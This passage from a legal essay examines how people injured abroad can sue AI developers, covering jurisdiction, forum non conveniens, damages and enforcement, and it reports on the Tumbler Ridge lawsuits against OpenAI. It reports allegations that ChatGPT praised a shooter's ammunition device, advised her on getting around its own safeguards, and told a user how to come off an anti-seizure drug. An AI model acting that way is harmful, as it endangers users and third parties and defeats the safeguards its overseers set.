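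Suppose instead that Esi used a health app from a start-up in Accra that pays the developer for access to its model. She can easily sue the start-up, but it may have no money. The developer will say that the start-up's instructions to the model caused the bad answer, and the start-up will blame the model. If the start-up downloaded an open-weight model (one that anyone can run on their own computers), the developer may never have known that the app existed, and it will have no record of the conversation. Suing the start-up can still help, because in many common-law countries a claimant who sues a local company can ask the court to add a foreign one to the same case.

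### A court with power over the company

Esi would probably rather sue in Ghana. Its High Court can let a claimant serve papers on a defendant abroad in certain kinds of cases, and she would argue that hers qualifies because the injury happened in Kumasi. If the company appears and argues about who was at fault, it generally accepts the court's jurisdiction. So if it has no property in Ghana, its lawyers may advise it to stay away, let Esi win by default and contest the judgment when she tries to collect.

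A US state's courts can hear claims from anywhere in the world against a company that is "at home" in that state. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the Supreme Court narrowed this test, holding that a company is normally at home only where it is incorporated and where it has its main office. The Court therefore ruled against Argentines who had sued the German carmaker in California and accused a subsidiary of taking part in kidnappings and killings under Argentina's military dictatorship. Under this rule, Esi can sue a San Francisco developer in California, or in Delaware if it is incorporated there. If she had used DeepSeek, American courts would almost certainly lack jurisdiction over her claim, however many Americans use the product.

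The same limits make it harder to combine many claims in one court. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the Supreme Court barred people from other states from joining a California suit over a blood thinner, because the manufacturer was not at home in California and those plaintiffs had neither bought nor taken the drug there. If similar faults in chatbots made by companies in California and Washington State hurt people in Ghana, the victims may need two lawsuits, one in each state.

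### When a judge sends the case away

A California court with jurisdiction may still decline the case under forum non conveniens. OpenAI has filed a motion on that ground against people suing from abroad.

The American test comes from *Gulf Oil Corp. v. Gilbert* (1947), in which a Virginian whose warehouse had burned down sued in New York. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal and told judges to weigh private and public interests. The private interests include how easily the parties can obtain documents, inspect the scene and compel witnesses to attend. The public interests include the court's backlog, the burden on jurors with no connection to the dispute, and the difficulty of applying another jurisdiction's law. But a judge should rarely disturb the plaintiff's choice of court unless the balance strongly favors the defendant.

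*Piper Aircraft Co. v. Reyno* (1981) weakened that presumption for foreigners. A small plane built in Pennsylvania crashed in the Scottish Highlands, killing six Scots. Their representative admitted that she sued in the United States because its law was more favorable. The Supreme Court held that before dismissing such a case, a judge must find that another court is available and adequate. Less favorable law in that court should ordinarily carry little weight, unless the remedy there is so poor that it amounts to none. The Court also held that a foreign plaintiff's choice "deserves less deference", reasoning that a foreigner, unlike an American suing at home, probably hasn't picked a convenient court.

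California's own courts follow similar rules. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), the families of Norwegian and Swedish heart patients sued the Californian manufacturer of an allegedly defective heart valve. The state's Supreme Court upheld an order pausing the cases so that the families could sue in Scandinavia. The manufacturer had promised to accept jurisdiction there, provide documents, make its employees available as witnesses, waive time limits that had expired in the meantime, and pay any judgment.

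Esi's mother would face an argument much like Shiley's. Her doctors, pharmacist and medical records are in Ghana, while the engineers and test results are in California. Nobody needs to inspect a crash site or a warehouse. California is the better place for a trial mostly about how the company tested its model, and Ghana is better for one mostly about what caused her kidneys to fail.

Under *Spiliada* (1986), a defendant in an English court has to show that another court is clearly more appropriate. Even then, the claimant can keep the case in England by showing that she would not get justice in the other court. In *Lubbe v. Cape* (2000), more than 3,000 South Africans with asbestos-related claims kept their case in London because they had no way to fund such complex litigation at home. The Zambian villagers who sued Vedanta kept theirs in London for a similar reason, although the UK Supreme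 Court thought Zambia was otherwise the proper place for it. Esi's mother could make the same argument, but only against a company that an English court had jurisdiction over.

EU courts cannot apply the doctrine when the defendant is based in the EU. In *Owusu v. Jackson* (2005), a British man hit a sandbank while diving in Jamaica and was left paralysed. He sued the owner of the Jamaican villa where he had been staying, and brought the case in England while Britain was still in the EU. The European Court of Justice held that the English court had to hear the case, even though Jamaica had closer links to the accident. EU judges can now pause a case if a similar one is already under way outside the EU, but they cannot decline it as inconvenient. British courts have been free to apply the doctrine again since Britain left the EU system. A Ghanaian hurt by a chatbot would therefore be much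 more certain of having the case heard in the developer's home court if the developer were French than if it were Californian.

### What the studies of dismissals found

In 1987, the legal scholar David Robertson published a survey of lawyers for plaintiffs whose cases American courts had dismissed for forum non conveniens. Only 18% of the personal injury plaintiffs and 20% of the commercial ones had filed again abroad, according to Cassandra Burke Robertson (2010), in *Transnational Litigation and Institutional Choice*. David Robertson concluded that such cases "hardly ever make it to trial in a foreign forum". American judges still sometimes describe these dismissals as transfers, as if the plaintiff would continue the case in the other country.

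His survey is almost 40 years old, and some of the plaintiffs who gave up may have had weak claims. But defendants behave as if he was right. Cassandra Burke Robertson mentions a company that asked an American court to dismiss a case, arguing that the plaintiff could collect a judgment more easily in Hong Kong. A defendant would be unlikely to argue that unless it doubted that anyone would sue there.

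*Sticky Beliefs About Transnational Litigation* (Whytock 2023) reviews research on what lawyers and judges commonly assume about transnational cases. One assumption is that judges dismiss a case only if the plaintiff can sue in an adequate court elsewhere. Michael Lii studied 692 federal decisions on forum non conveniens and found that judges considered the alternative court unavailable or inadequate in only 18% of them. Judges found the courts adequate 67% of the time even for countries with the worst rule-of-law ratings. Joel Samuels read every published federal decision on forum non conveniens since 1982 and found that judges often skipped the question or barely analyzed it.

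Whytock also tested the theory behind *Piper*, that a plaintiff's nationality matters only as a proxy for convenience. If so, nationality should make little difference after controlling for where the injury and the defendant's conduct took place. In his data, judges were about 25% more likely to dismiss a foreigner's case than an American's, other things being equal. The effect was large among judges nominated by Republican presidents and not statistically significant among those nominated by Democrats. This suggests that a foreign plaintiff's chances depend partly on the judge's views on letting foreigners sue in America.

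Whytock examined about 8 million federal civil cases filed since 1988 and found that disputes between Americans and foreigners under state law were a small and declining share. American plaintiffs filed most of them. These findings do not support the fear, which the Supreme Court relied on in *Piper*, that foreigners are flooding American courts. Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg found in 1996 that foreigners won 63% of federal cases between an American and a foreigner. They attributed this to foreigners expecting unfair treatment and therefore pursuing only their strongest claims.

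These findings are about federal courts. Esi's mother might well sue in a Californian state court, and researchers have much less data on those.

### Whose law sets the damages

Even a judge who keeps the case may apply Ghanaian law. Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes, who favor the law of the place of harm, argued that modern American rules make judges more likely to apply their own law to foreign accidents. Whytock found little sign of bias in federal judges' decisions on injuries and other torts with a foreign connection. The judges applied American law in an estimated 37% of them. The rate was almost 90% when the parties and events were all or mostly American, and about 15% when they were all or mostly foreign.

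The mother is Ghanaian and was injured in Ghana, but the company is Californian and did its testing in California. To choose between the two places' laws, California's judges ask which government's policy would suffer more if they ignored its law. She could cite *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), in which the state's Supreme Court refused to apply a Mexican limit on damages after a Mexican man died in a car crash. The court reasoned that Mexico had no interest in protecting Californian defendants. But that crash happened in California, and in *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010) the same court applied Oklahoma's law to asbestos exposure in Oklahoma, which ended the victim's claim against a boiler manufacturer.

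Esi herself could be in a better position. Her terms of use are governed by Californian law, and the state's courts have read such clauses in business contracts to cover related tort claims. If a judge applied the clause to her tort claim and refused to enforce the $100 cap, she would benefit from the more generous Californian law, even though the clause was meant to protect the company.

Californian law would add little to her damages for lost earnings, since a court would still base them on what she earned in Kumasi. She would gain more from damages for pain and suffering, which American juries set without a fixed scale, and from the possibility of punitive damages.

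### Time, money and company

Esi has two years to bring an injury claim in California and three in Ghana, normally counted from the injury or from when she should have discovered its cause. If her claim has expired in Ghana, California generally treats it as expired too. She could easily spend two years finding out that ibuprofen caused her kidney failure and looking for an American lawyer. If a California judge then dismisses her case after two more years of argument, she may be too late in Ghana unless the company has promised not to use the time limit as a defense.

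She can't pay a lawyer by the hour. American lawyers often take injury cases for about a third of the award and charge nothing if they lose, but they usually have to advance the cost of a kidney specialist, a machine-learning expert, translators and travel. A losing plaintiff in America does not normally pay the other side's lawyers, unlike the families from Arica who lost to Boliden in Sweden. In England, investment funds pay for many large group claims, but a 2023 UK Supreme Court ruling made many of their contracts unenforceable, and the funds had to rewrite them.

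Claimants could share costs with other victims. American judges rarely allow class actions for personal injuries, because medical histories differ and the chatbot may have given each person a different answer. They more often let people file separately and then coordinate the cases, so that the lawyers question the engineers once for everybody. English group claims work similarly, with each claimant joining by name. Since 2020, EU law has required member states to let approved organizations sue on behalf of groups of consumers, but the EU rules they enforce mainly protect consumers in the EU.

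Under OpenAI's terms, 1,000 claimants with the same lawyers would be divided into 20 batches of 50. Twenty arbitrations would cost far less than 1,000, but the 20 arbitrators could reach 20 different conclusions about the same fault. Esi also doesn't know of anyone else who asked about ibuprofen.

### Evidence on the company's servers

Esi can save her conversation, but it proves only what the chatbot answered. To show that the company was careless, she needs to know which version of the model she used, how the company tested it on questions about drugs, and whether anyone had reported the same mistake. Asking the question again proves little, because a chatbot may answer differently each time and the company may have replaced the model by then.

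In California, her lawyers could demand these records and question engineers under oath. In many other countries, a claimant has to identify the documents she wants much more precisely, which is hard when she has never seen the company's files.

A federal statute, section 1782, gives foreign claimants some of the same access. It lets a federal court order a person or company in its district to provide documents or testimony for a foreign case. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the foreign case need not have started, as long as it is within reasonable contemplation. So Esi could ask a judge in San Francisco for the test records, read them, and decide whether to sue in Kumasi. The judge can refuse, particularly if the request is very broad or seems designed to get around a foreign court's limits on evidence. The statute does not cover private commercial arbitration abroad.

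She would still need an American lawyer to make the request and an expert to understand what came back. Nobody would pay them a share of the award for that step alone.

### Winning at home and collecting abroad

If Esi wins $200,000 in Ghana and the company has no assets there, she has to ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment. California enforces foreign money judgments without a treaty, and most other states have similar laws. But a judge must refuse if the foreign legal system lacks impartial courts or fair procedures, or if the foreign court had no jurisdiction over the company. If the company never appeared in Kumasi and has no office there, it will argue that the Ghanaian court lacked jurisdiction. A judge may also refuse if the claimant sued in breach of an agreement to settle the dispute elsewhere, so Esi can still lose at this stage because of the terms of use, even if a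 Ghanaian judge disregarded them.

The best-known failure to collect began with a successful forum non conveniens motion. Ecuadorians sued Texaco in New York over oil pollution in the Amazon, and in 2001 Texaco persuaded the court to dismiss the case by arguing that Ecuador was a more convenient forum. Cassandra Burke Robertson writes that this looked like a wise choice, since plaintiffs rarely filed again and foreign damages were usually lower. But these plaintiffs did file again in 2003, after Texaco had merged with Chevron, and an expert for the Ecuadorian court recommended an award of $27 billion. In 2010, Robertson expected Chevron to have trouble attacking a court system that Texaco had praised.

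The court ordered Chevron to pay about $18 billion in 2011, and Ecuador's highest court later reduced this to about $9.5 billion. Chevron had few assets in Ecuador and refused to pay. In 2014, a federal judge in New York found that the plaintiffs' American lawyer, Steven Donziger, and his team had obtained the judgment by fraud, including by promising the Ecuadorian judge a bribe. Some of the evidence was unused documentary footage that Chevron had obtained under section 1782. Donziger denies the bribery, and his supporters point out that Chevron gave large payments to a key witness. An appeals court upheld the New York ruling in 2016. The plaintiffs also tried to collect in Canada, where the courts would not let them take a Canadian subsidiary's assets to pay its parent's debt. They have collected nothing from the judgment.

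Nicaraguan banana workers had a similar experience. They had used DBCP, a pesticide that can make men sterile and that the United States had largely banned by 1979. After American courts dismissed such cases, Nicaragua passed a law that required foreign companies to deposit large sums before they could defend themselves, set minimum damages and made courts presume that the pesticide had caused a worker's sterility. In 2005, a Nicaraguan court awarded about $97 million to 150 workers, or roughly $650,000 each. A federal judge in Florida refused to enforce the award in 2009, partly because the law had denied the companies a fair hearing, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2011.

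Other Latin American countries have also responded to American dismissals. Cassandra Burke Robertson describes a model law, drafted by the Latin American Parliament, that lets national courts award damages at the level available under the relevant foreign law. She warned that dismissals might backfire on American companies as foreign courts began to award large sums. The pesticide cases suggest that laws passed in response to dismissals can hurt plaintiffs too, because the more a law favors them over foreign defendants, the easier it is for an American judge to refuse enforcement. Ghana would do better to apply the same burden of proof to Ghanaian and foreign developers.

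These two disputes are extreme, and American courts enforce ordinary foreign judgments much more readily. A treaty would make enforcement more predictable. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention requires its members to enforce each other's civil judgments if the case had one of the listed connections to the country that decided it. It has been in force since 2023, and its members include the EU, Ukraine, Uruguay, Britain and a few smaller European countries such as Albania and Montenegro. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it. Neither Ghana nor China is a member.

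Even if Ghana and the United States both joined the Convention, Esi might not benefit. For physical injuries, it covers a judgment if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country that issued the judgment, wherever the person was hurt. The company would argue that it acted in California, where it trained and tested the model. Esi would argue that the act was the answer that appeared on her phone in Kumasi, but there is no settled case law on whether that argument would succeed. Her judgment would more clearly qualify if the company had appeared in court in Ghana and argued its case, so the company has a reason not to appear.

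### What one claim and a thousand are worth

A lawyer would probably turn Esi down. Suppose, for illustration, that she sues in California and has a 0.5 chance of persuading the judge to set aside the terms of use. That would also remove the clause naming San Francisco, leaving her with a 0.4 chance of surviving a forum non conveniens motion. Her chance of then proving fault and causation is 0.4, and her chance of collecting is 0.9. Her chance of succeeding at all four steps is 0.072, so her $200,000 claim has an expected value of $14,400. A lawyer who takes a third can expect $4,800, which would not pay for the experts.

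A thousand such claims are worth $14.4 million together, and the lawyer's expected share rises to $4.8 million, while the cost of proving what was wrong with the model hardly changes. But the claims probably depend on the same rulings, so combining them does not spread the lawyer's risk. If they all succeed or fail together, there is a 92.8% chance of receiving nothing and a 7.2% chance of winning $200 million. Only a large firm or an investment fund could take that risk. If Ghanaian law reduced each award to $50,000, the lawyer's expected share would fall to $1.2 million.

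The 7.2% also matters to the developer, because it would be the claim rate in Ghana if every injured user there joined the suit. That is just short of the 8% at which the company in the earlier example began to protect people abroad, and the developer's own legal fees might make up the difference. If only one in ten joined, the rate would be 0.7%.

### Who could remove the barriers

The company could remove several of these obstacles by changing its contract. OpenAI and Anthropic already let European consumers use local courts and law, and could offer Ghanaians the same. They could also drop the liability cap for physical injuries and appoint an agent in Accra to receive legal papers. If a company agreed in advance to pay final Ghanaian judgments, Esi would not need a second lawsuit to collect. These changes would cost a company little unless people had good claims, but a company might not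 volunteer because it would then have to pay those claims.

Judges could do much to help foreign claimants without new legislation. A Californian judge who sends a case to Ghana can require the company to accept jurisdiction there, waive the time limit, hand over its records and pay whatever the Ghanaian court awards, much as Shiley promised to do for the Scandinavian families. An appeals court can strike out such conditions, as one did in the Bhopal case with the requirement that Union Carbide satisfy any Indian judgment. Judges could also give a foreign plaintiff's choice of court as much weight as an American's, as the Washington State Supreme Court did when it rejected that part of *Piper* in 1990. Whytock notes that the United States has already promised, by treaty, to give citizens of some countries equal access to its courts.

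Legislatures have the most power to remove these obstacles, but each can remove only some of them. California could abolish forum non conveniens for companies based in the state, but it could not ban arbitration clauses, because federal law overrides state rules that single them out. Congress could ban them, and in 2022 it let people who allege sexual harassment or assault avoid them. Ghana's parliament could make harsh consumer terms void in Ghanaian courts and require AI companies to keep a local office or insurance, but it cannot make a California court enforce the resulting judgments.

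In the illustrative calculation, a law that voided the terms of use would double the value of Esi's claim to $28,800. Abolishing forum non conveniens alone would raise it to $36,000, and doing both would raise it to $72,000. Even that might not cover the cost of proving what was wrong with the model, and no change to the rules on courts or contracts would remove that cost.

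## What has happened when people abroad sued AI and platform companies

Foreigners have begun to test these barriers against an AI developer, most fully in the lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then shot and killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counts another 27 people wounded. By November, 41 lawsuits against OpenAI were pending in a federal court in San Francisco, and the company was asking the judge to send them to Canada.

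### What OpenAI knew before the shooting

OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT eight months before the shooting. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the company's automated systems flagged her account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. She kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

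The two sides disagree about how OpenAI decided not to call the police. The plaintiffs allege that employees who reviewed the conversations saw a credible threat to real people and recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). In complaints filed in September, plaintiffs also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled these employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that this was false and that public relations had no part in such decisions. OpenAI says the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

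ChatGPT's answers to the shooter have since become a second issue. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two *Mother Jones* articles, which reported that the chatbot praised an ammunition device she had made and advised her on getting around its own safeguards. This could matter a great deal in court, because judges are often reluctant to hold a company liable for failing to stop someone else's crime, but giving dangerous answers is closer to an ordinary product defect.

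### Why Canadians sued in California

The first suit was in Canada. In March, 12-year-old Maya Gebala, her mother and her sister sued OpenAI in the British Columbia Supreme Court. The shooter had hit Maya three times, leaving her with a brain injury and paralysis on one side. The family accused OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT without enough safety testing and of failing to report the shooter. They soon withdrew the case. In April, their Vancouver lawyers and Edelson PC, an American firm known for suing technology companies, filed seven suits in San Francisco for the Gebalas and other families.

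John Rice, one of the Vancouver lawyers, told Mach (2026, *Broader remedies, no caps on damages*) that they had moved because the damages available in British Columbia are "massively dwarfed" by those in California. British Columbia's wrongful death law mainly replaces money that the dead person would have provided. A 12-year-old provides none, so her parents have little to claim. In 2017, a young child who lost a parent could expect at most about C$35,000 for the loss itself. California lets a jury compensate parents for losing a child's companionship, with no general cap on the amount.

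Canada's Supreme Court has also capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978, and the cap is now a little under C$500,000 after inflation. It does not apply to the cost of care or lost earnings, so Gebala could still recover a large amount in Canada, and the move to California probably makes the most difference to bereaved parents.

It also gave the families American lawyers who charge nothing unless they win. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), Edelson PC offered people in the town those terms. A firm that pays for years of litigation itself needs the prospect of a large award, so California's higher damages help explain why such a firm was available.

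Mediation between the parties failed over the summer. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Kwon publicly answered that the company would continue to engage in good faith. On 2 September, 30 people who had been at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, filed complaints, bringing the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

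The province then sued OpenAI too, on 21 September, according to AFP's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026). It had hired lawyers in Vancouver and California in July, partly to seek money for rebuilding, including a new school. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports that Niki Sharma, then the attorney general, announced that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history. The local school district has also sued.

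### Which country should hear the cases

None of the plaintiffs is suing over their own use of ChatGPT, so OpenAI's terms of use should not bind them. But like Esi's mother, they cannot rely on the clause naming San Francisco, so OpenAI could invoke forum non conveniens.

MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the cases should be heard in British Columbia because the victims, police officers, mental-health providers and school officials are there, along with much of the evidence on what caused the shooting, and a Californian court cannot compel those witnesses to testify. OpenAI also argued that the lawsuits would overlap with Canada's examination of its own institutions, and that California has only a "generalized interest" in claims against companies based there. By 18 September, it had filed dozens of these motions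 to dismiss. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) quotes one that lists firearms regulation, mental-health treatment and local policing among the British Columbian policy matters at stake.

OpenAI's best argument against hearing the case in California is that the witnesses it needs are elsewhere. To share the blame with others, it will want to show what the police knew about the shooter, how she got her guns and whether a clinic missed warning signs, and all of these events took place outside California.

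The families and survivors responded on 5 November, arguing that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the shooter's account was based in California and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some families with little more than funeral costs (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The first argument is probably stronger, because under the Supreme Court's *Piper* ruling the second works only if recovering funeral costs amounts to no remedy at all.

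The province's suit weakens OpenAI's argument based on British Columbia's interests, because the government responsible for those interests chose to sue in California. That may not be decisive, since India's government also chose an American court after the Bhopal gas leak, and the New York judge dismissed the case in favor of India's courts.

No ruling on the forum motion had been reported by 5 December 2026.

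### The First Amendment and the duty to warn

On 18 November, OpenAI gave the judge other reasons to end the cases. It argued that conversations with a chatbot deserve the same free-speech protection under the US Constitution's First Amendment as books and video games, and that neither the company nor Altman had a duty to warn the police.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had argued in October that there was such a duty. He relied on a Californian precedent that requires a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone to take steps to protect that person, and he argued that ChatGPT had played a similar role for the shooter. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The precedent may also be hard to apply because Californian law generally limits the therapist's duty to threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Stacey's argument could therefore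 depend largely on whether the shooter's messages pointed to the school or anyone in it.

The free-speech argument fits what ChatGPT told the shooter better than what OpenAI's staff did after they read her messages, because deciding not to call the police is hard to compare to publishing a book. In the 2025 Florida case over a teenager's suicide, the judge declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but that decision does not bind a court in California.

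These arguments would affect claimants everywhere. If OpenAI had no duty to warn under Californian law, a Kenyan shooting victim who relied on that law would lose for the same reason as a Canadian. But if OpenAI won its forum motion, it would give up its First Amendment defense at trial, because a British Columbian court would not apply the First Amendment. If the families won in Canada and had to collect in California, OpenAI might recover part of that defense by arguing that enforcing the judgment would offend American public policy on free speech.

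### The order on the chat logs

In the only significant ruling so far, issued on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's conversations sealed. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for exchanges about weapons and explosives, which the plaintiffs had asked her to withhold.

OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the RCMP's continuing investigation to justify sealing. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked her to seal anything, and that the province opposed sealing. Courts apply different tests to sealing and forum motions, but Corley would not accept OpenAI's account of what British Columbia needed when the province disagreed, and OpenAI's forum motion depends partly on a similar account.

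The order may also help other claimants get evidence. OpenAI had relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that often stops private litigants from getting people's messages from the companies that hold them. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the law covers ChatGPT. If other judges agree, someone like Esi's mother would face one fewer obstacle when asking for a chat history. In this case, a provincial government asked OpenAI for the logs and got nothing, but litigation in San Francisco is about to make most of them public.

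### Other foreign claimants in California

Some foreign parents have sued in California's state courts instead. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother sued there over her daughter's death. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a Chinese national allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. They accuse ChatGPT of practising medicine without a license.

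In the epilepsy case, as in Esi's, a user asks about a prescription drug, gets a dangerous answer and follows it. Whether it is a cross-border claim depends on where the daughter was living, which her nationality does not establish. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so she may well have been somewhere else. If she died in the United States, a judge would have little reason to send the case abroad. If she was in China, OpenAI could argue that her doctors and medical records are there, much as it has argued about witnesses in British Columbia. It is also unclear where the Canadian mother's daughter used ChatGPT. Foreign claimants could learn more from that case if she used it in Canada.

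### The Ontario ruling

Canadian news publishers, including the *Toronto Star*, *The Globe and Mail* and the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, sued OpenAI in Ontario, accusing it of copying their articles to train its models. OpenAI objected to being sued there as well. It argued that whatever it had done took place outside Canada and that an American court should hear the case, according to *Ontario court confirms jurisdiction in OpenAI copyright dispute*. The Ontario Superior Court disagreed in November 2025. The province's Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

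OpenAI has told a Canadian court that Canadian publishers should sue in the United States, and an American court that the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs should sue in Canada. The positions can be reconciled, because the publishers' complaint is about how OpenAI trained its models, while the shooting involved many people in British Columbia. But in Ontario the company stressed that it had acted outside Canada, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs make nearly the same point when they say its staff reviewed the shooter's account in California.

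The first Ontario judge found that OpenAI's connection with the province was not weak and that the United States was not a clearly better place for the case. She let the publishers sue some of the OpenAI companies they had named but dismissed the claims against four others. Sookman (2025), a Canadian technology lawyer, criticised parts of her reasoning for overlooking leading cases. He also noted that she had not decided whether Canadian copyright law reaches what OpenAI did, so the publishers could win the right to sue in Ontario and then lose if the law does not cover copying outside Canada.

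Someone injured by a chatbot in Ontario might find it easier to sue there than the publishers did. Canadian courts normally accept jurisdiction over a tort committed in the province, and an injury suffered there is often enough to show one. The ruling does not bind courts in Ghana or Kenya, but judges in common-law countries often consult each other's decisions, and this one is a recent example of a court refusing to send a dispute with an AI developer to the developer's home country.

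### Content moderators and Ethiopian victims in Kenya

Kenyan courts have gone further with Meta, which owns Facebook. Meta's contractor in Nairobi, Sama, employed moderators to remove violent and sexual posts from the platform. Sama also labelled disturbing text for OpenAI. Daniel Motaung, a South African former moderator at Sama, sued Meta and Sama in 2022 over his working conditions and his dismissal, which followed his attempt to organise his colleagues. About 185 other moderators sued in 2023, alleging that they had lost their jobs unlawfully. More than 140 of them were later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

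Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was a foreign company that did not operate in the country. Employment judges rejected this argument in both cases, and Kenya's Court of Appeal upheld their rulings in September 2024. The parties in the larger case had tried to settle in 2023, but the talks failed.

The other Kenyan case concerns the 2021 murder of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, in Ethiopia. During the war in the Tigray region, Facebook users posted his name and photograph with accusations against him, and gunmen killed him outside his home soon afterward. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he had asked Facebook to remove the posts and that it acted too late. In December 2022, he sued Meta in Nairobi with another Ethiopian, Fisseha Tekle, and a Kenyan rights group, the Katiba Institute. They want Meta to change how Facebook promotes posts, hire more moderators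 for African languages and create a compensation fund of roughly $2 billion.

In April 2025, Kenya's High Court held that it could hear the case against Meta. The moderators responsible for Ethiopian posts had worked in Nairobi, though Meta was based outside Kenya and the harm occurred outside it too. The ruling applied reasoning much like the argument for home courts to a country where the company had outsourced part of its safety work.

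That limits how far the Kenyan decisions help people whom AI systems injure. A developer that pays contractors in Nairobi to label data or review conversations has a link to Kenya that a court could use to establish jurisdiction, at least when the claim concerns that work. A company that only lets Kenyans open its website has a weaker link. Developers can also move the work. Meta moved its moderation to another contractor and later to Ghana, where by 2025 lawyers were preparing new claims for moderators.

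The Kenyan rulings settled only where the cases could be heard. If the claimants win damages and Meta refuses to pay, they may have to ask a California court to enforce the judgment. Their position there would be stronger than if they had won by default, because Meta's lawyers argued in the Kenyan courts. But the lawyers were there to contest jurisdiction, which does not always count as accepting it.

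### The Rohingya suit

Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California and failed. Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2017 and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. In 2018, Facebook admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Two American law firms, including Edelson PC, which now acts for the Tumbler Ridge families, filed the refugees' suit in December 2021, seeking at least $150 billion.

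A federal judge dismissed the suit because the refugees had filed it too late, more than four years after the worst of the attacks and over twice California's usual limit. They could not easily argue that they had discovered Facebook's role later, because UN investigators had publicly criticised the company in March 2018. But refugees who had just lost their homes and relatives were unlikely to know about American filing deadlines.

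Meta could also defend itself with Section 230, an American statute that protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. The refugees' lawyers expected this defense and asked the court to apply Myanmar's law if Meta raised it. Claimants from poor countries usually want American law for its higher damages, but here it included an immunity Meta could invoke. A chatbot's developer would find Section 230 harder to use, because its own model generates the answers.

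The suit also covered only Rohingya living in the United States, so even a complete victory would have given nothing directly to the refugees in camps in Bangladesh.

### How the claimants compare

| Claimants | Where they sued | Income level of the country they came from or worked in | Lawyers | Government's position | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge families and survivors | San Francisco | High | Canadian and American firms, the latter paid only if they win | The province supports them and has sued too | Forum motion undecided |
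| Canadian news publishers | Ontario | High | Commercial law firm | One publisher is publicly owned | Case may proceed |
| Content moderators | Nairobi | Lower-middle | Kenyan lawyers with help from a British non-profit | The president has promised outsourcing companies protection from lawsuits | Cases may proceed |
| Ethiopian victims | Nairobi | Low | Kenyan lawyers with help from a British non-profit | No known support | Case may proceed |
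| Rohingya refugees | California | Lower-middle | American firms | Myanmar's army drove them out | Dismissed as too late |

The governments of British Columbia and Kenya differed in their support for claimants. British Columbia hired lawyers in two countries within five months of the shooting. In Kenya, President William Ruto complained in December 2024 about the trouble the lawsuits had caused Sama and told an audience that the law was changing so that nobody would take such companies to court again. A government that wants outsourcing jobs, as Kenya's does, may see a successful claimant as a threat to them.

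The plaintiffs also paid for lawyers in different ways. The Canadians could offer an American firm a share of potentially very large damages. The moderators and the Ethiopians depended on Foxglove, the British non-profit, which chooses cases partly for their wider importance. Foxglove could not support everyone who receives bad medical advice.

### What the Canadian cases can tell a claimant in a poorer country

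The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have almost every advantage that successful claimants had in the older cases against mining and oil companies. Their claims concern a single notorious event, the company admits it had flagged the shooter, and dozens of plaintiffs can share the cost of proving what its staff did. If they still cannot keep their cases in San Francisco, lawyers will be wary of representing a lone patient in Nairobi.

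In one respect, though, Canadians have a harder argument than Ghanaians or Kenyans, because nobody seriously doubts that British Columbia's courts are adequate. A Ghanaian could argue that she could not fund a complex trial at home. American judges seldom accept such arguments, but a loss for the Canadians would not by itself defeat her case.

How much a Canadian victory would help other people would depend on the judge's reasons. If Corley kept the cases because OpenAI's staff made the important decisions in California, her reasoning would help anyone who complains about how a Californian company designed, tested or monitored its model, including the Nairobi patient. If she relied instead on the province's support, people whose governments stay out of the dispute or side with the company would gain much less.

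Even after a helpful ruling, small claims would have a low expected value. Using the earlier illustrative chances, a $200,000 claim by Esi's mother has an expected value of $28,800. If a Canadian victory doubled her chance of surviving a forum motion from 0.4 to 0.8, that would rise to $57,600. A lawyer who took a third could expect $19,200, which might not cover the cost of the experts.

### The rulings to watch

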